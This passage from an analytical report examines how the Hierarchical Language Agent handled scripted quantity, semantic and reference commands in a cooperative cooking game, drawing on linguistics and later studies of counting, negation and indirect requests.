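For HLA's 7 reference commands out of 10, this gives (0.892 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 0.40 to 0.89. The interval for 10 out of 10 is about 0.72 to 1.00, so the two overlap. If HLA's three reference failures were scattered at random over the twenty quantity and reference commands, all three would land in the same category about 21% of the time. It is plausible that HLA handles references less accurately than quantities, but this test alone doesn't establish it.

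The gap on quantity between HLA and the slow-only agent is better supported. The interval for the slow-only agent's 4 out of 10 is about 0.17 to 0.69, entirely below HLA's. A gap of a single command, such as 0.70 with the interpretation stage and 0.60 without it, is almost no evidence of a real difference.

Even these intervals understate the uncertainty. They are calculated as if the ten commands were a random sample of what players say, but Liu and colleagues wrote them. Nine of the ten quantity commands are requests for one, two or three chopped vegetables, repeated for onions, tomatoes and lettuces. An agent that can handle one of these commands will usually handle similar ones, so the ten results provide less information than results from ten unrelated commands would.

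The pass rule hides a different kind of uncertainty. If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it passes a command with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Success on each attempt | Chance of passing the command |
|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

An agent that gets a command wrong one time in five therefore passes it 94% of the time, and would pass all ten commands in a category slightly more than half the time. HLA's score of 1.00 on quantity means only that it succeeded in at least 30 of 50 attempts. Its 0.70 on reference could mean anywhere from 21 to 41 successes. An agent could get every fifth request wrong and still receive a perfect score, though a player would certainly notice the errors.

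Reporting the successes out of 50 would have removed this problem with no extra work. More commands would have helped with the other problem. *CookBench* (2025), a test of planning in a simulated kitchen, has about 7,197 instructions in each of two languages, including vague ones that never name the dish. For household requests, *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) uses 3,000 commands with ambiguous references, but these are 750 commands each written at four levels of ambiguity, not 3,000 independent trials. Even with 750 trials, a success rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

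### Which part of HLA caused the failures?

HLA failed four of the thirty commands, one semantic and three reference. To find the source of each failure, Liu and colleagues checked the Slow Mind's output and replaced any mistakes with the correct intention and completion judgement. If the Fast Mind still failed, they attributed the failure to it as well.

All four failures began with the Slow Mind. It failed on the request to repeat two Cathy Soups and reduced "Why are we always short of tomatoes?" to "None". When the player asked for help with a David Soup "again", it wrote an intention to cook a Bob Soup and an Alice Soup. The paper doesn't specify the fourth command.

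With the mistakes corrected, the Fast Mind still failed in 33% of cases in one category and in none in the other. The paper's table lists the 33% under semantic commands, but the only example in the text is the request for Cathy Soups, a reference command. The table's two columns are probably swapped. HLA failed three reference commands, and one out of three is 33%, but it failed only one semantic command, so counting commands there could give only 0% or 100%. The version that Liu and colleagues published in the conference proceedings omits the appendix with this table, so it can't be used to check.

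If this reading is correct, the Slow Mind's interpretation was the only problem in three of the four failures, and the Fast Mind would have caused the fourth even if the interpretation had been right. That fits the idea that HLA's weak point was understanding. It is little evidence about language agents in general, because Liu and colleagues did not analyze the other agents' failures this way, and those were far more numerous.

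### Sixty volunteers

The thirty commands came from a script. In the volunteer study, 60 people played with the agents, 15 on each of the four maps. Liu and colleagues left out the no-Executor agent, which could barely move. The table gives the average scores from the competition phase, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Map | HLA | Slow-only | Fast-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 114.4 (19.4) | 80.9 (29.1) | 92.5 (21.7) |
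| Partition | 100.3 (36.4) | 33.0 (27.1) | 57.7 (37.9) |
| Bottleneck | 130.3 (19.7) | 102.4 (35.6) | 103.8 (30.6) |
| Quick | 117.2 (45.3) | 60.8 (48.5) | 71.2 (50.2) |

HLA's lead over the fast-only agent was about 22 points on Ring and 27 on Bottleneck, but more than 40 on Partition and Quick. Players on Partition can't finish an order alone, so they may have depended more on talking to the agent. Everything happens faster on Quick, so responding quickly helps more. Both explanations are reasonable, but we can't choose between them from the scores.

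The scores are an even weaker measure of how often the agents misread people. At least one volunteer never sent a message, so the agents had nothing to misread in those games. With the other volunteers, a team could score well because the agent understood its partner, or because it responded quickly and made sensible soups on its own. A misread command also may not lower the score. If a player asks for an onion and the agent chops a tomato that the next order needs, the team gains.

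Liu and colleagues also measured the share of each agent's actions that were "valuable", meaning that an open order needed them. For chopping, HLA scored 83%, the fast-only agent 77% and the slow-only agent 57%. This measure could penalise an agent for obeying the player. If the player asked for a chopped onion that no order needed, chopping it would not count as valuable, although it would pass the thirty-command test.

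The volunteers' opinions relate more directly to language. When they compared how accurately the agents communicated, HLA led each of the others by more than 20 percentage points. The fast-only agent also beat the slow-only one by about 20 points, even though it had the weaker language model. According to the volunteers' feedback, the main reason was the slow-only agent's delay. People apparently judged late answers to be worse, so these ratings reflect both understanding and speed, much as the test scores do.

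### Has anyone repeated the test with newer models?

Nobody appears to have published results from rerunning the thirty commands on a model from 2025 or 2026. Liu and colleagues suggested replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 to improve the semantic scores, but didn't report trying it.

Later papers have used the same game for other purposes. The HLA scores in *DPMT* come from games without commands. Zhang and colleagues tested their agent with scripted partners and with people, and compared it with two general designs for language agents, ReAct and Reflexion. They measured scores, delays and players' preferences.

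The test could be rerun, since the paper's GitHub repository, *Hierarchical Language Agent* by HosnLS, includes the kitchen and all four agents. Its instructions explain how to play a game and watch the replay, but they don't mention a script for the thirty commands. Anyone repeating the test would probably have to rebuild the order lists from the paper's description and decide what counts as success.

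The scores from 2023 can't be used to predict how a current model would do. Today's models are far better at language than GPT-3.5 and would probably have little trouble with the wording of most of the thirty commands. They could still fail, because the agent also has to act in the kitchen. *DuoCook* (2026), a test inspired by Overcooked in which the players don't communicate, gives some idea of how hard that is. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35% of the orders, and three of the five models completed 12.5% or less. Between 15% and 50% of the models' actions were impossible or aimed at the wrong square. Each model played each of the 20 maps only once, so the ranking is uncertain. The models also had to plan from images and choose where to aim, which the Executor handles in HLA. With an Executor to handle movement, a current model might well pass nearly all of the thirty commands, but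 no one has published that result.

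## Why does an agent chop the wrong number?

To carry out "Chop 3 tomatoes", an agent has to read the number, decide whether three is exact or a minimum, keep track of what it has chopped, and stop. HLA passed all ten quantity commands in the tests, but none went above three. Liu and colleagues also told the model in its completion prompt that doing too much was fine, so an agent could get a perfect score and still chop too many.

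### Ten small numbers

| Form | Commands |
|---|---|
| Digit after the verb | "Chop 1 Onion", "Please chop 3 onions", "Help me cut 2 tomatoes", "Chop 1 Lettuce", "help me to chop 3 lettuces" |
| Number word | "Chop two onions", "Cut one Tomato" |
| Unusual word order | "3 chopped tomatoes please", "2 lettuces chop" |
| "Once" | "Cook Alice Soup once" |

A language model should have little trouble reading these numbers, even in "2 lettuces chop". No command contains a vague amount, such as "a few", or a limit, such as "no more than two".

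"Cook Alice Soup once" is the only command for which the agent must work out which actions to count. Getting an Alice Soup into the pot takes four macro actions, and only the last counts towards "once".

"3 chopped tomatoes please" also differs from the other commands because it specifies a result. If three chopped tomatoes were already on the counter, the agent could satisfy the player by pointing them out. That would not satisfy "Chop 3 tomatoes", which specifies an action. HLA probably loses this difference. Its interpretation prompt turns numbers into repeated actions, so both requests would likely become "Chop Tomato 3 times".

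### Does "three" rule out four?

People sometimes use a number as a minimum. *What Exactly do Numbers Mean?* (Huang, Spelke and Snedeker, 2013) gives an example in which Bonnie needs to borrow two chairs and David says he has two in his office. His answer is true even if he has five. But if someone says that a bicycle has two wheels, they mean exactly two.

Linguists disagree about which of these is the basic meaning. Laurence Horn argued in 1972 that a number in a sentence means only "at least" that many, and that listeners infer the upper limit. Kennedy and Syrett (2019), in *Numerals denote degree quantifiers*, illustrate the reasoning with a baseball player, Mookie, who "got three hits". A cooperative speaker would have said if Mookie had got four, so the listener concludes that he didn't. The listener expects the speaker to give as much information as the conversation requires, a rule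 that the philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called a maxim of Quantity. "Some" works the same way. "I ate some of the ice cream" suggests that the speaker left some, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of it" without contradiction.

Other linguists hold that "three" means exactly three, and much of their evidence comes from children. In an experiment that Huang and colleagues describe, five-year-olds accepted "some" when "all" was true, but rejected "Two of the horses jumped over the fence" when three had jumped. If young children tend to miss the inference, their exact reading of "two" must come from somewhere else. But children might learn the inference earlier for numbers, since counting makes the alternatives familiar. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the inference should not arise, and used "some" to check that it didn't. Adults and two-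 and three-year-olds still read the numbers as exact. According to Kennedy and Syrett, most of the research now treats the upper limit as part of the meaning, though there is no agreement on how it gets there.

If a player asks for three chopped tomatoes and the agent chops four, theories differ about what went wrong. On Horn's account, the agent did what the words literally ask but missed the inference that a player who wanted four would have said "four". If "three" means exactly three, the agent did not do what the words ask. On either account, it should normally have stopped at three. Grice made the same point about practical help. If he needs four screws while mending a car, he expects his helper to hand him four, "rather than two or six".

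The purpose of a request can change whether a number is a minimum, an exact amount or a maximum. In Kennedy and Syrett's examples, a player who has to get three hits to win the batting title may get four, but a player who has to get three hits to finish with an average of precisely .345 must get exactly three. "Mookie can make three errors" sets a maximum. In the cooking game, "We need 3 tomatoes for these orders" gives the agent a minimum, while "You can use 3 tomatoes" gives it a maximum. An agent that always treats numbers as minimums would misread the second request as "use at least 3 tomatoes".

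Chopping an extra tomato also uses time and counter space. On the Quick map, it takes about 2.3 seconds at the board, plus walking time, and the agent may have to clear the tomato off the counter later.

### A completion check that accepts extras

For short-term requests such as "Chop 3 tomatoes", HLA's completion prompt includes the line "It is OK if you've done more than he asks", so the command counts as complete once the agent has chopped at least three.

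Such a rule is useful because if the check required exactly three tomatoes, an agent that had already chopped four could never complete the command. The rule lets HLA move on after chopping too many, but it doesn't help HLA stop in time.

Stopping in time depends largely on the Fast Mind. Under its prompt, each action happens once and the model must repeat it as often as needed, so Llama 2 has to detect when its list already contains three "Chop Tomato" entries. The Slow Mind's check may come too late to help. In the latency test, a round of chatting and checking took 1.88 seconds on average, while choosing an action took 1.00 second. Even if the check began as soon as the third tomato was chopped, the Fast Mind would usually have chosen its next action before the check finished.

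Neither the paper nor the instructions in the HosnLS repository specify whether a fourth tomato counted against an agent in the thirty-command test. If the testers stopped the clock when the third tomato was ready, they would not have seen a fourth. Success on a quantity command therefore doesn't show that the agent stopped at the requested number.

The order lists also made the agent more likely to stop early and less likely to chop too many. Because no open order needed the requested tomatoes, HLA's selection rule steered the agent away from them both before and after the third one. In an ordinary game with several tomato orders open, the same rule could steer it towards a fourth. HLA's perfect score is therefore stronger evidence that it doesn't stop early than that it doesn't chop too many.

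### Following "Chop 3 tomatoes" through the log

The following game is invented, but its log has the same format as the input to HLA's completion check. The game starts with no chopped tomatoes, and the player chops one without mentioning it.

| Event | Agent's log | Chopped tomatoes in the kitchen | Is the command complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chops its first tomato | Chop Tomato × 1 | 1 | No |
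| Agent chops its second | Chop Tomato × 2 | 2 | No |
| Player chops one | Chop Tomato × 2 | 3 | Depends on whose tomatoes count |
| Agent chops its third | Chop Tomato × 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Agent chops another before the check answers | Chop Tomato × 4 | 5 | Yes, since extras are allowed |

HLA stops chopping too early if GPT-3.5 answers "Yes" after the second tomato. It then goes back to the orders, and no later check makes it resume the command. The log makes this mistake less likely by writing the count as a number, but it only combines consecutive identical actions. If HLA had stopped chopping to rescue a soup, the log might read "Chop Tomato × 2, Plate Cathy Soup × 1, Chop Tomato × 1", and GPT-3.5 would have to add the counts from both tomato entries.

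The last row shows an overshoot. The agent started another tomato while the check was running, and the check still passed. If the agent now reports "I've chopped 3", the sentence is arguably literally true on Horn's account, but the player will plan around the wrong number.

HLA prompts GPT-3.5 to judge whether the agent has fulfilled the request, counting only actions the agent has certainly done itself, so a tomato chopped by the player doesn't count. This works if the player wants three tomatoes from the agent on top of their own. But if the player wants three in total and has chopped one to speed things up, the agent will keep chopping after there are enough.

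Counting the tomatoes on the counter would solve that problem, but it would fail when the player used one of the agent's tomatoes. If the agent had chopped three and the player put one into a soup, the agent would count two and chop a replacement. To handle both cases, the program would need to record who chopped each tomato and what happened to it, and the agent would still have to know which total the player had in mind.

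### One soup, then another

A command with no number can also lead to a quantity error. "Cook Bob Soup" normally means one Bob Soup. In the One Command experiment, a scripted player asked for a Bob Soup at the start of the game and then only chopped ingredients. The order for Bob Soup appeared only once, at the start, so a second one would earn nothing. Liu and colleagues ran the experiment five times on the Quick map with the same sequence of orders, and compared it with games in which the player gave no command.

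The fast-only agent kept making Bob Soup after the order for it was gone. It had no completion check, so it dropped a command only after nine macro actions. Serving one Bob Soup takes six, which left at least three under the old command, enough to chop and mix the ingredients for another. The agent also took about 3.6 seconds to produce each action and its message, so nine actions involved more than half a minute of waiting in a 100-second game, not counting the time spent walking and chopping.

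Liu and colleagues fixed α at the level HLA uses for an unfinished command, so the agent could not give the orders more weight even after nine actions. A fixed limit can also end a command too soon. This agent could chop at most nine onions before dropping a player's request for ten.

The table shows the average scores that the paper gives as figures, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Agent | No command | One command |
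|---|---|---|
| HLA | 55.0 (5.5) | 47.0 (11.2) |
| HLA, Fast Mind with Llama 2 7B | 64.0 (2.0) | 40.0 (16.4) |
| HLA, Slow Mind with Llama 2 70B | 43.0 (16.3) | 31.0 (16.4) |
| Slow-only | 1.0 (2.0) | −7.0 (6.8) |
| Slow-only, estimating its own probabilities | −14.0 (12.0) | −20.0 (0.0) |

The no-Executor agent scored −20, the minimum, because it missed every order. Liu and colleagues show the fast-only agent's scores only in a bar chart. They report that when given no command, this agent served the right soups but scored lower than HLA, mainly because it was slow.

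HLA made the Bob Soup and went back to the orders. Its average score was 8 points lower than without a command, which could easily be chance in five games. The average fell by 24 points for the version with the smaller Fast Mind, although it used the same Slow Mind to judge whether the command was complete. A good completion check is evidently not enough if the model that picks the actions handles the command badly.

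### Can current models count and stop?

Current models can count far beyond three. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models rows of identical symbols and measured the longest row each model could usually count exactly. The median limit was 50 symbols and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and its Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Accuracy dropped abruptly beyond each model's limit.

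Small models also count short lists well. In *The Position Curse* (2026), versions of Qwen3.5 counted the items in lists of up to 20. The 2-billion-parameter version was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion version 96% and the 9-billion version 100%. HLA's Fast Mind used a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, so a smaller model could now do its counting.

An action log is harder to count than a plain list because it mixes the tomato entries with other actions. When Dai and Fan mixed target items with others and asked six open-weight models for an immediate answer, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, even though the same models easily handled those counts in an unmixed row. The Fast Mind does this kind of counting, though the problem should be milder because a kitchen log is usually short.

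Writing down a running total avoids much of the difficulty. Three models that Dai and Fan tested could track values over sequences up to several times longer than their counting limits when they could write the values down. HLA's "Chop Tomato × 2" is such a written total, but only the Slow Mind receives it.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering improves counting. In Dai and Fan's test of 77 models, turning reasoning on left the median counting limit unchanged. But in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points when models counted items scattered through a passage, although accuracy still fell when large counts came with long passages. The results may differ because a model can find scattered items one by one and keep track of them, but has no way to mark its place in a row of identical symbols. If so,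 numbering the entries in an action log should help an agent count them.

Longer tasks make this kind of record-keeping harder. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes agents that lose track of which actions they have completed as their history grows. A game of Overcooked, however, is too short for the log to grow much.

Even agents that do the work correctly have trouble stopping. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured how long coding agents continued after their first correct fix. In successful runs, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after that point, and the pattern also appeared with recent models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Some of those steps may be sensible checking, because it is harder to verify a code fix than to count three tomatoes on a counter.

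Many agent programs still let the model decide when it has finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks. In OpenAI's, for example, a run ends when the model writes an answer of the right type without calling another tool. Some frameworks also cap the number of steps, but the survey classes the cap as a backstop, not as evidence that the task is complete. Under its nine-action rule, the fast-only agent treated reaching the cap as evidence that it had completed the task.

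*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes letting ordinary code, rather than the model, decide whether a task is finished. The agent submits a claim that it has finished, and the code checks the claim against a fixed description of the task and a record of events that the agent cannot alter. In HLA, the Executor could keep such a record, because it detects when each tomato reaches the counter. The task description would still have to specify whether the player's own tomatoes count and whether four is acceptable.

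## Why do agents miss hints, exclusions and slang?

The player names an action for the agent in only two of the ten semantic commands: "Chop but except tomato and lettuce" and "Just pass me toma and don't ask why". In the other eight, the player mentions a food and leaves the agent to work out the rest.

| What makes it hard | Commands |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | "Chop but except tomato and lettuce" |
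| Clipped or substitute name | "Just pass me toma and don't ask why", "The green cabbage looks perfect!", "D soup!" |
| Warning or reminder | "Bob Soup is about to timeout!", "Oh god, I forget the alice soup order", "Come on! There is a cathy order!" |
| Complaint in question form | "Why are we always short of tomatoes?", "Can't you see the lettuce, uh?" |
| Statement of need | "I need more onions" |

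Some commands belong in two rows of the table. "The green cabbage looks perfect!" uses an odd name for the lettuce and also sounds like a compliment. "Just pass me toma" shortens "tomato", and HLA also has no macro action for passing things. The closest is "Chop Tomato", after which the Executor leaves the chopped tomato on a counter where the player may be able to reach it.

HLA passed all of these except "Why are we always short of tomatoes?"

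### From a complaint to a request

Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* gives "Open the window" as an example of a direct request. *Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025) gives "This soup needs salt" as an example of an indirect one. The sentence is an opinion about the soup and may also be a request to pass the salt.

The philosopher John Searle explained in 1975 how such remarks can work as requests. A request makes sense only if the listener can do the action and the speaker wants it done, so a speaker can hint at a request by mentioning either condition. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability. In the kitchen, "I need more onions" states what the player wants. "Can't you see the lettuce, uh?" is about ability, since a cook has to find the lettuce before chopping it. The warnings about soups mention neither condition but give the agent a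 reason to act.

The listener still has to notice that the speaker means more than the words. Another of Grice's maxims, that speakers should be relevant, helps with this. If a remark seems irrelevant when taken literally, the listener looks for a meaning that makes it relevant. People do this without thinking about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, someone who hears "Could you close the door?" usually closes the door instead of answering "Yes".

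For the complaint about tomatoes, the reasoning might go like this:

1. The player has asked why the team is always short of tomatoes.
2. The player wants the team to score, so the message should have something to do with making soup.
3. An explanation would not help much, because knowing the cause of the shortage puts no tomatoes on the counter.
4. The question presupposes that the team is short of tomatoes, and "always" suggests that the player is annoyed about it.
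5. More chopped tomatoes would end the shortage.
6. The agent can chop tomatoes, and the player knows this.
7. The player therefore probably wants the agent to chop tomatoes.

Only steps 1 and 4 come from the wording. The others depend on knowing the players' goals and the agent's abilities. An agent that misses step 3 will answer the question and chop nothing. Even step 7 doesn't settle how many tomatoes to chop, and "always" could mean that the player wants a steady supply.

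People often don't speak plainly to a program, though doing so might prevent these misreadings. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) found in experiments that people tend to phrase their instructions to robots indirectly, especially in situations with established social conventions. People also seem to value a partner that understands them. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 36 people did physical tasks with a robot, and the half whose robot understood indirect requests rated the teamwork higher and trusted the robot more. Two experimenters secretly controlled the robot's speech and movements, so the experiment didn't test whether a language model can understand such requests.

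### Everything except tomato and lettuce

"Chop but except tomato and lettuce" is clumsy English, but its meaning is exact. The agent has to start with everything it can chop and take away the vegetables that the player named:

{onion, tomato, lettuce} \ {tomato, lettuce} = {onion}

The command doesn't contain the word "onion", so the agent has to know which vegetables the kitchen has. If the kitchen also had carrots, the command would leave two choices.

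An agent that only looked for familiar words would find "chop", "tomato" and "lettuce" and chop the two vegetables it should leave alone. *RuCL* (2026), which presents a method for training models that handle images and text, calls this mistake "keyword fixation" in its grading rubric. Its example is a model that picks the red object when asked which one is not red.

The order list made the test harder. As in the other onion tests, every open order had to be for Bob Soup, so HLA's selection rule gave both forbidden vegetables a value of 0.5 and the onion a value of 0. HLA still passed, as did the slow-only and fast-only agents in the runs that Liu and colleagues show on their website. It is unclear whether an agent that chopped a tomato first and an onion afterwards would have failed. With only three vegetables to choose from, an agent could also reach the onion by luck within a minute.

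### Newer models and the word "not"

Some recent robots do far worse with exclusions than HLA did. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It paired ordinary instructions with negated ones for the same scene, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". One model, π0.5, trained only on ordinary instructions, succeeded on 92.77% of the ordinary instructions and 2.60% of the negated ones. In a cooking task with a real robot arm, it succeeded in 49 of 50 ordinary trials and none of the 50 negated ones.

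Those failures look like keyword fixation. A robot choosing at random between a hamburger, fries and chips would avoid the chips two times out of three. A robot that handles objects well but succeeds less than 3% of the time is probably reaching for the object named in the instruction.

Li and colleagues also tried rewriting each instruction as a positive one before the robot received it, much as HLA's interpretation stage does. Success on negated instructions rose to 55.70%, but success on ordinary ones fell to 71.58%, apparently because the rewriting introduced mistakes. The rewriting model had only 2 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. Training the robot on negated examples worked best, at 88.60%. Another method, which adjusts a small part of the model and needs no new robot demonstrations, reached 88.45%. The original robot could evidently do the movements but had not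 learned how "except" changes an instruction.

Language models have trouble with negation even when they aren't controlling a robot. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then inserted a "not". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it often gave the same answer, such as "Madrid", to the negated one. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%, within a range of 37% to 71% across all eight models.

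The models repeated an answer more often when they had been confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to a mechanism inside four of the open models. When the question contains a "not", some parts of the network weaken the original answer while others strengthen a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" for a capital city. If the original answer is strong enough, the model still gives it. The subtraction in the formula above, by contrast, removes excluded items however prominent they are.

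A kitchen command should be easier than these questions. The player names the excluded vegetables, so the model doesn't have to recall them, and the command is a more ordinary request than asking what is not the capital of Spain. The result suggests that passing the test's only exclusion command is weak evidence of handling exclusions in general, though it doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 5 would chop a tomato when told not to.

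The wording of an exclusion can also matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation is written with a prefix, such as "un-", or with "not". A fair test of exclusions in the cooking game would therefore include "no tomatoes", "anything but tomatoes" and "leave the tomatoes" as well as "except".

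### Short names and nicknames

"Toma" and "D soup" are easy because only one vegetable starts with "toma" and only one of the four soups has a name that starts with D. The spelling of "green cabbage" doesn't help the agent identify lettuce. The agent receives the kitchen as text, so it can't look for something green. It has to know that lettuce is green and leafy and that onions and tomatoes don't resemble cabbage. If the kitchen also had cabbage, the player would probably mean that instead.

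Some nicknames have nothing to do with what the thing looks like. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who calls an orange bottle "Eric". General knowledge doesn't help the robot identify "Eric", so it has to check with the person. Two players who invent a name for a corner of the kitchen create the same problem, but none of the thirty test commands contains such a name.

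A simple program could pass six of the ten semantic commands by looking for the name of a food in each message, then chopping it if it is a vegetable and cooking it if it is a soup. It would need to allow for plurals and missing capitals. With "toma", "green cabbage" and "D soup" added to its list of names, it would pass nine, as many as HLA. It would fail only the exclusion, and it would pass the tomato complaint that HLA missed.

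Such a program would be a bad partner because it would start chopping when the player said "Enough tomatoes!" or "The lettuce looks great, thanks". The test can't detect this problem. All ten of its semantic commands count as requests, so it penalises an agent for missing a request but never for acting on one that wasn't made. "The green cabbage looks perfect!" is a request in the test, but a player who had just received some chopped lettuce might say it as praise.

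### Why did HLA ignore the tomato complaint?

The Slow Mind rewrote "Why are we always short of tomatoes?" as "None", the output its prompt prescribes for messages such as "Never mind". The prompt has no example of a complaint phrased as a question, but it twice gives the instruction to copy questions word for word. Near the end, it adds that GPT-3.5 should interpret a message "only if it is not a question".

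This instruction didn't cause the failure, because GPT-3.5 didn't follow it. If it had, the intention would have been the question itself instead of "None". HLA would probably still have failed, because its completion check counts every question as complete immediately. The agent would have sent the player a reply about tomatoes and gone back to the orders. It might still have chopped some tomatoes if it had promised to in the reply, since the Fast Mind's prompt contains the latest chat message.

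"Can't you see the lettuce, uh?" is also a question, and HLA passed it. GPT-3.5 may have ignored the instruction and recognised a request, or the Fast Mind may have chopped a lettuce in response to the player's raw words or the chat message. Liu and colleagues don't give the intention for this command, so either is possible.

The prompt is also inconsistent. One of its examples contains the question "Can you take charge of the rest?", and the sample answer treats it as a request to cook the remaining soups. The prompt therefore doesn't make clear which questions GPT-3.5 should copy and which it should interpret.

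The model may also be at fault. GPT-3.5 treated a complaint about the food supply as if it contained no request, even though none of the prompt's examples of empty messages resembles it. A better model might have recognized the request. The choice of model does matter, because HLA passed only four semantic commands when its Slow Mind used Llama 2 70B with the same prompt.

However, a better model might also follow instructions better. It would then copy the question faithfully, the completion check would mark it as complete, and the player would get an explanation instead of a tomato. The prompt therefore seems the bigger problem, even though it doesn't explain why the output was "None". Testing GPT-3.5 with an example of a complaint added to the prompt, and a current model with the original prompt, would help show whether the prompt or the model matters more, but Liu and colleagues report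 neither test.

The order list may have contributed too. For this command, every open order had to be for Alice Soup, which contains no tomato, and GPT-3.5 received that list along with the complaint. The team needed no tomatoes, so step 4 of the reasoning above was false. A human partner who checked the orders might also have ignored the complaint, or replied, "We don't need any."

### How well do newer models recognise hints?

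In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on indirect requests at three levels of directness. Each item has a picture of the situation, a remark, and four descriptions of what the speaker might want. The table gives the share of correct answers in English, with an example of each level.

| Example | All eight models | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
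| "Can you open the window?" | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| "I wish we had some fresh air" | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| "The air feels stuffy" | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The models did well when the remark contained a clue to the action, but much worse when it only described the situation. Their most common mistake was to treat a request as a plain statement, which is close to what GPT-3.5 did with the tomato complaint. They also made the opposite mistake of finding hidden meanings in simple remarks.

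All the hints in the kitchen test name a vegetable or a soup, so they are probably closer to "I wish we had some fresh air" than to "The air feels stuffy". GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, would likely recognise most of these hints. A remark such as "This pot has been empty for ages" would be a harder test. The figures from Kim and colleagues are rough, because the English part of their test has only 45 items across the three levels. When they swapped the pictures for unrelated ones, Gemini 3's overall score in English fell only from 0.93 to 0.80, so it could answer most items from the remark and the four options alone.

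Robot programs often sort messages before interpreting them, much as HLA does. *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026) describes a household system in which a language model first decides whether a message is an instruction. The system turns instructions into robot actions but only replies to questions and social remarks. If the model mistook a complaint for small talk, the robot would answer politely and do nothing. The paper measures how accurately models turn instructions into actions, and the better of two models produced exactly the correct sequence 67% of the time. It doesn't evaluate the replies to other messages, which would include replies to missed hints.

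### Serve, plate or cook?

Kim and colleagues could mark each answer right or wrong because every item had one correct option. A hint in the cooking game may have several good responses. After the hint "Bob Soup is about to timeout!", the work left to do depends on the state of the soup. If the player is already carrying it to the counter, the best response may be to get out of the way.

Liu and colleagues themselves interpret this kind of hint in two ways. In the body of the paper, they take "Alice Soup is about to timeout!" to mean "Cook Alice Soup", but in the Slow Mind's prompt, they interpret the same warning about a David Soup as "Serve David Soup once".

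The intentions "Cook Bob Soup" and "Serve Bob Soup" can lead to different actions. If a Bob Soup is ready in the pot, an agent with the intention "Cook Bob Soup" might start another one while the first burns. That agent can also stop before anyone has served the soup, because its intention is already complete. "Serve Bob Soup" suits a real order better because it covers whatever steps remain.

The paper doesn't specify which action counted as success, but the testers probably stopped timing when the soup went into the pot. In the run on the website, HLA passed "Oh god, I forget the alice soup order" in 25.3 seconds. Chopping two vegetables takes about 4.6 seconds on the Quick map, and the soup then has to cook for 15 seconds. That would leave less than six seconds for walking, mixing, plating and serving, plus the delay before each action.

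In a real game, that would be too early, because a player who warns about an order wants the team to serve it. The right response to a remark can depend on the situation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a robot, "It's dark in here," wanting it to turn on the lamp in the evening or open the curtains in the morning. A fairer test of "Bob Soup is about to timeout!" would include a real Bob Soup order, start the soup at a different stage each time, and check whether the team served it before the order expired.

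## Why is "do it again" hard to interpret?

"Do it again" is hard to interpret because the kitchen may hold no trace of what "it" was. Once the team has served a soup, nothing on the counters shows who cooked it or whether anybody asked for it. An agent can check a warning about a late soup by looking at the kitchen, but for "do it again" it has to rely on its own record of the game. The player relies on memory, which may not match that record.

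Six of the ten reference commands that Liu and colleagues wrote depend on an earlier command in this way.

| First command | Follow-up | What the agent must carry over | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chop 2 Onions" | "Chop it again" | The vegetable | One onion or two |
| "Chop 3 Tomatoes" | "One more please" | The action and the vegetable | Nothing, if all three are ready |
| "Cut one lettuce" | "Cut more!" | The vegetable | How many |
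| "Cook Bob Soup" | "Cook it again!" | The soup | Nothing |
| "Cook 2 cathy soup" | "Can you do it again?" | The action and the soup | One soup or two |
| "Cook david soup once" | "Help me with that again" | The action and the soup | How much of the work the player will do |

### "It", "again" and "one more"

"It" can refer to a thing or an event. In *Structured event anaphora and event individuation*, Nakamura gives the example of a man who runs five kilometres in 20 minutes and "did it a day before the competition", where "it" refers to the run. In "Can you do it again?", the verb "do" also suggests that "it" refers to an event.

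"Chop it again" is less clear. In the experiments reported in *Event versus entity co-reference* (2018), people continuing short stories strongly preferred "it" for things and "this" for events, with some exceptions. By that preference, "Chop it again" means that the agent should chop the two chopped onions finer. Onions can't be chopped any finer in the game, so a sensible listener rejects this reading and fetches new onions. In a real kitchen, both readings would be possible.

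"Again" signals that the speaker takes an earlier event of the same kind for granted, which linguists call a presupposition. Both the command "Cook it again!" and the question "Can you cook it again?" presuppose an earlier cooking. But "again" doesn't specify how much of the earlier event has to recur. Sometimes only the result matters. "Empty the pot again" makes sense if the pot was empty when the game began, even if nobody has ever emptied it.

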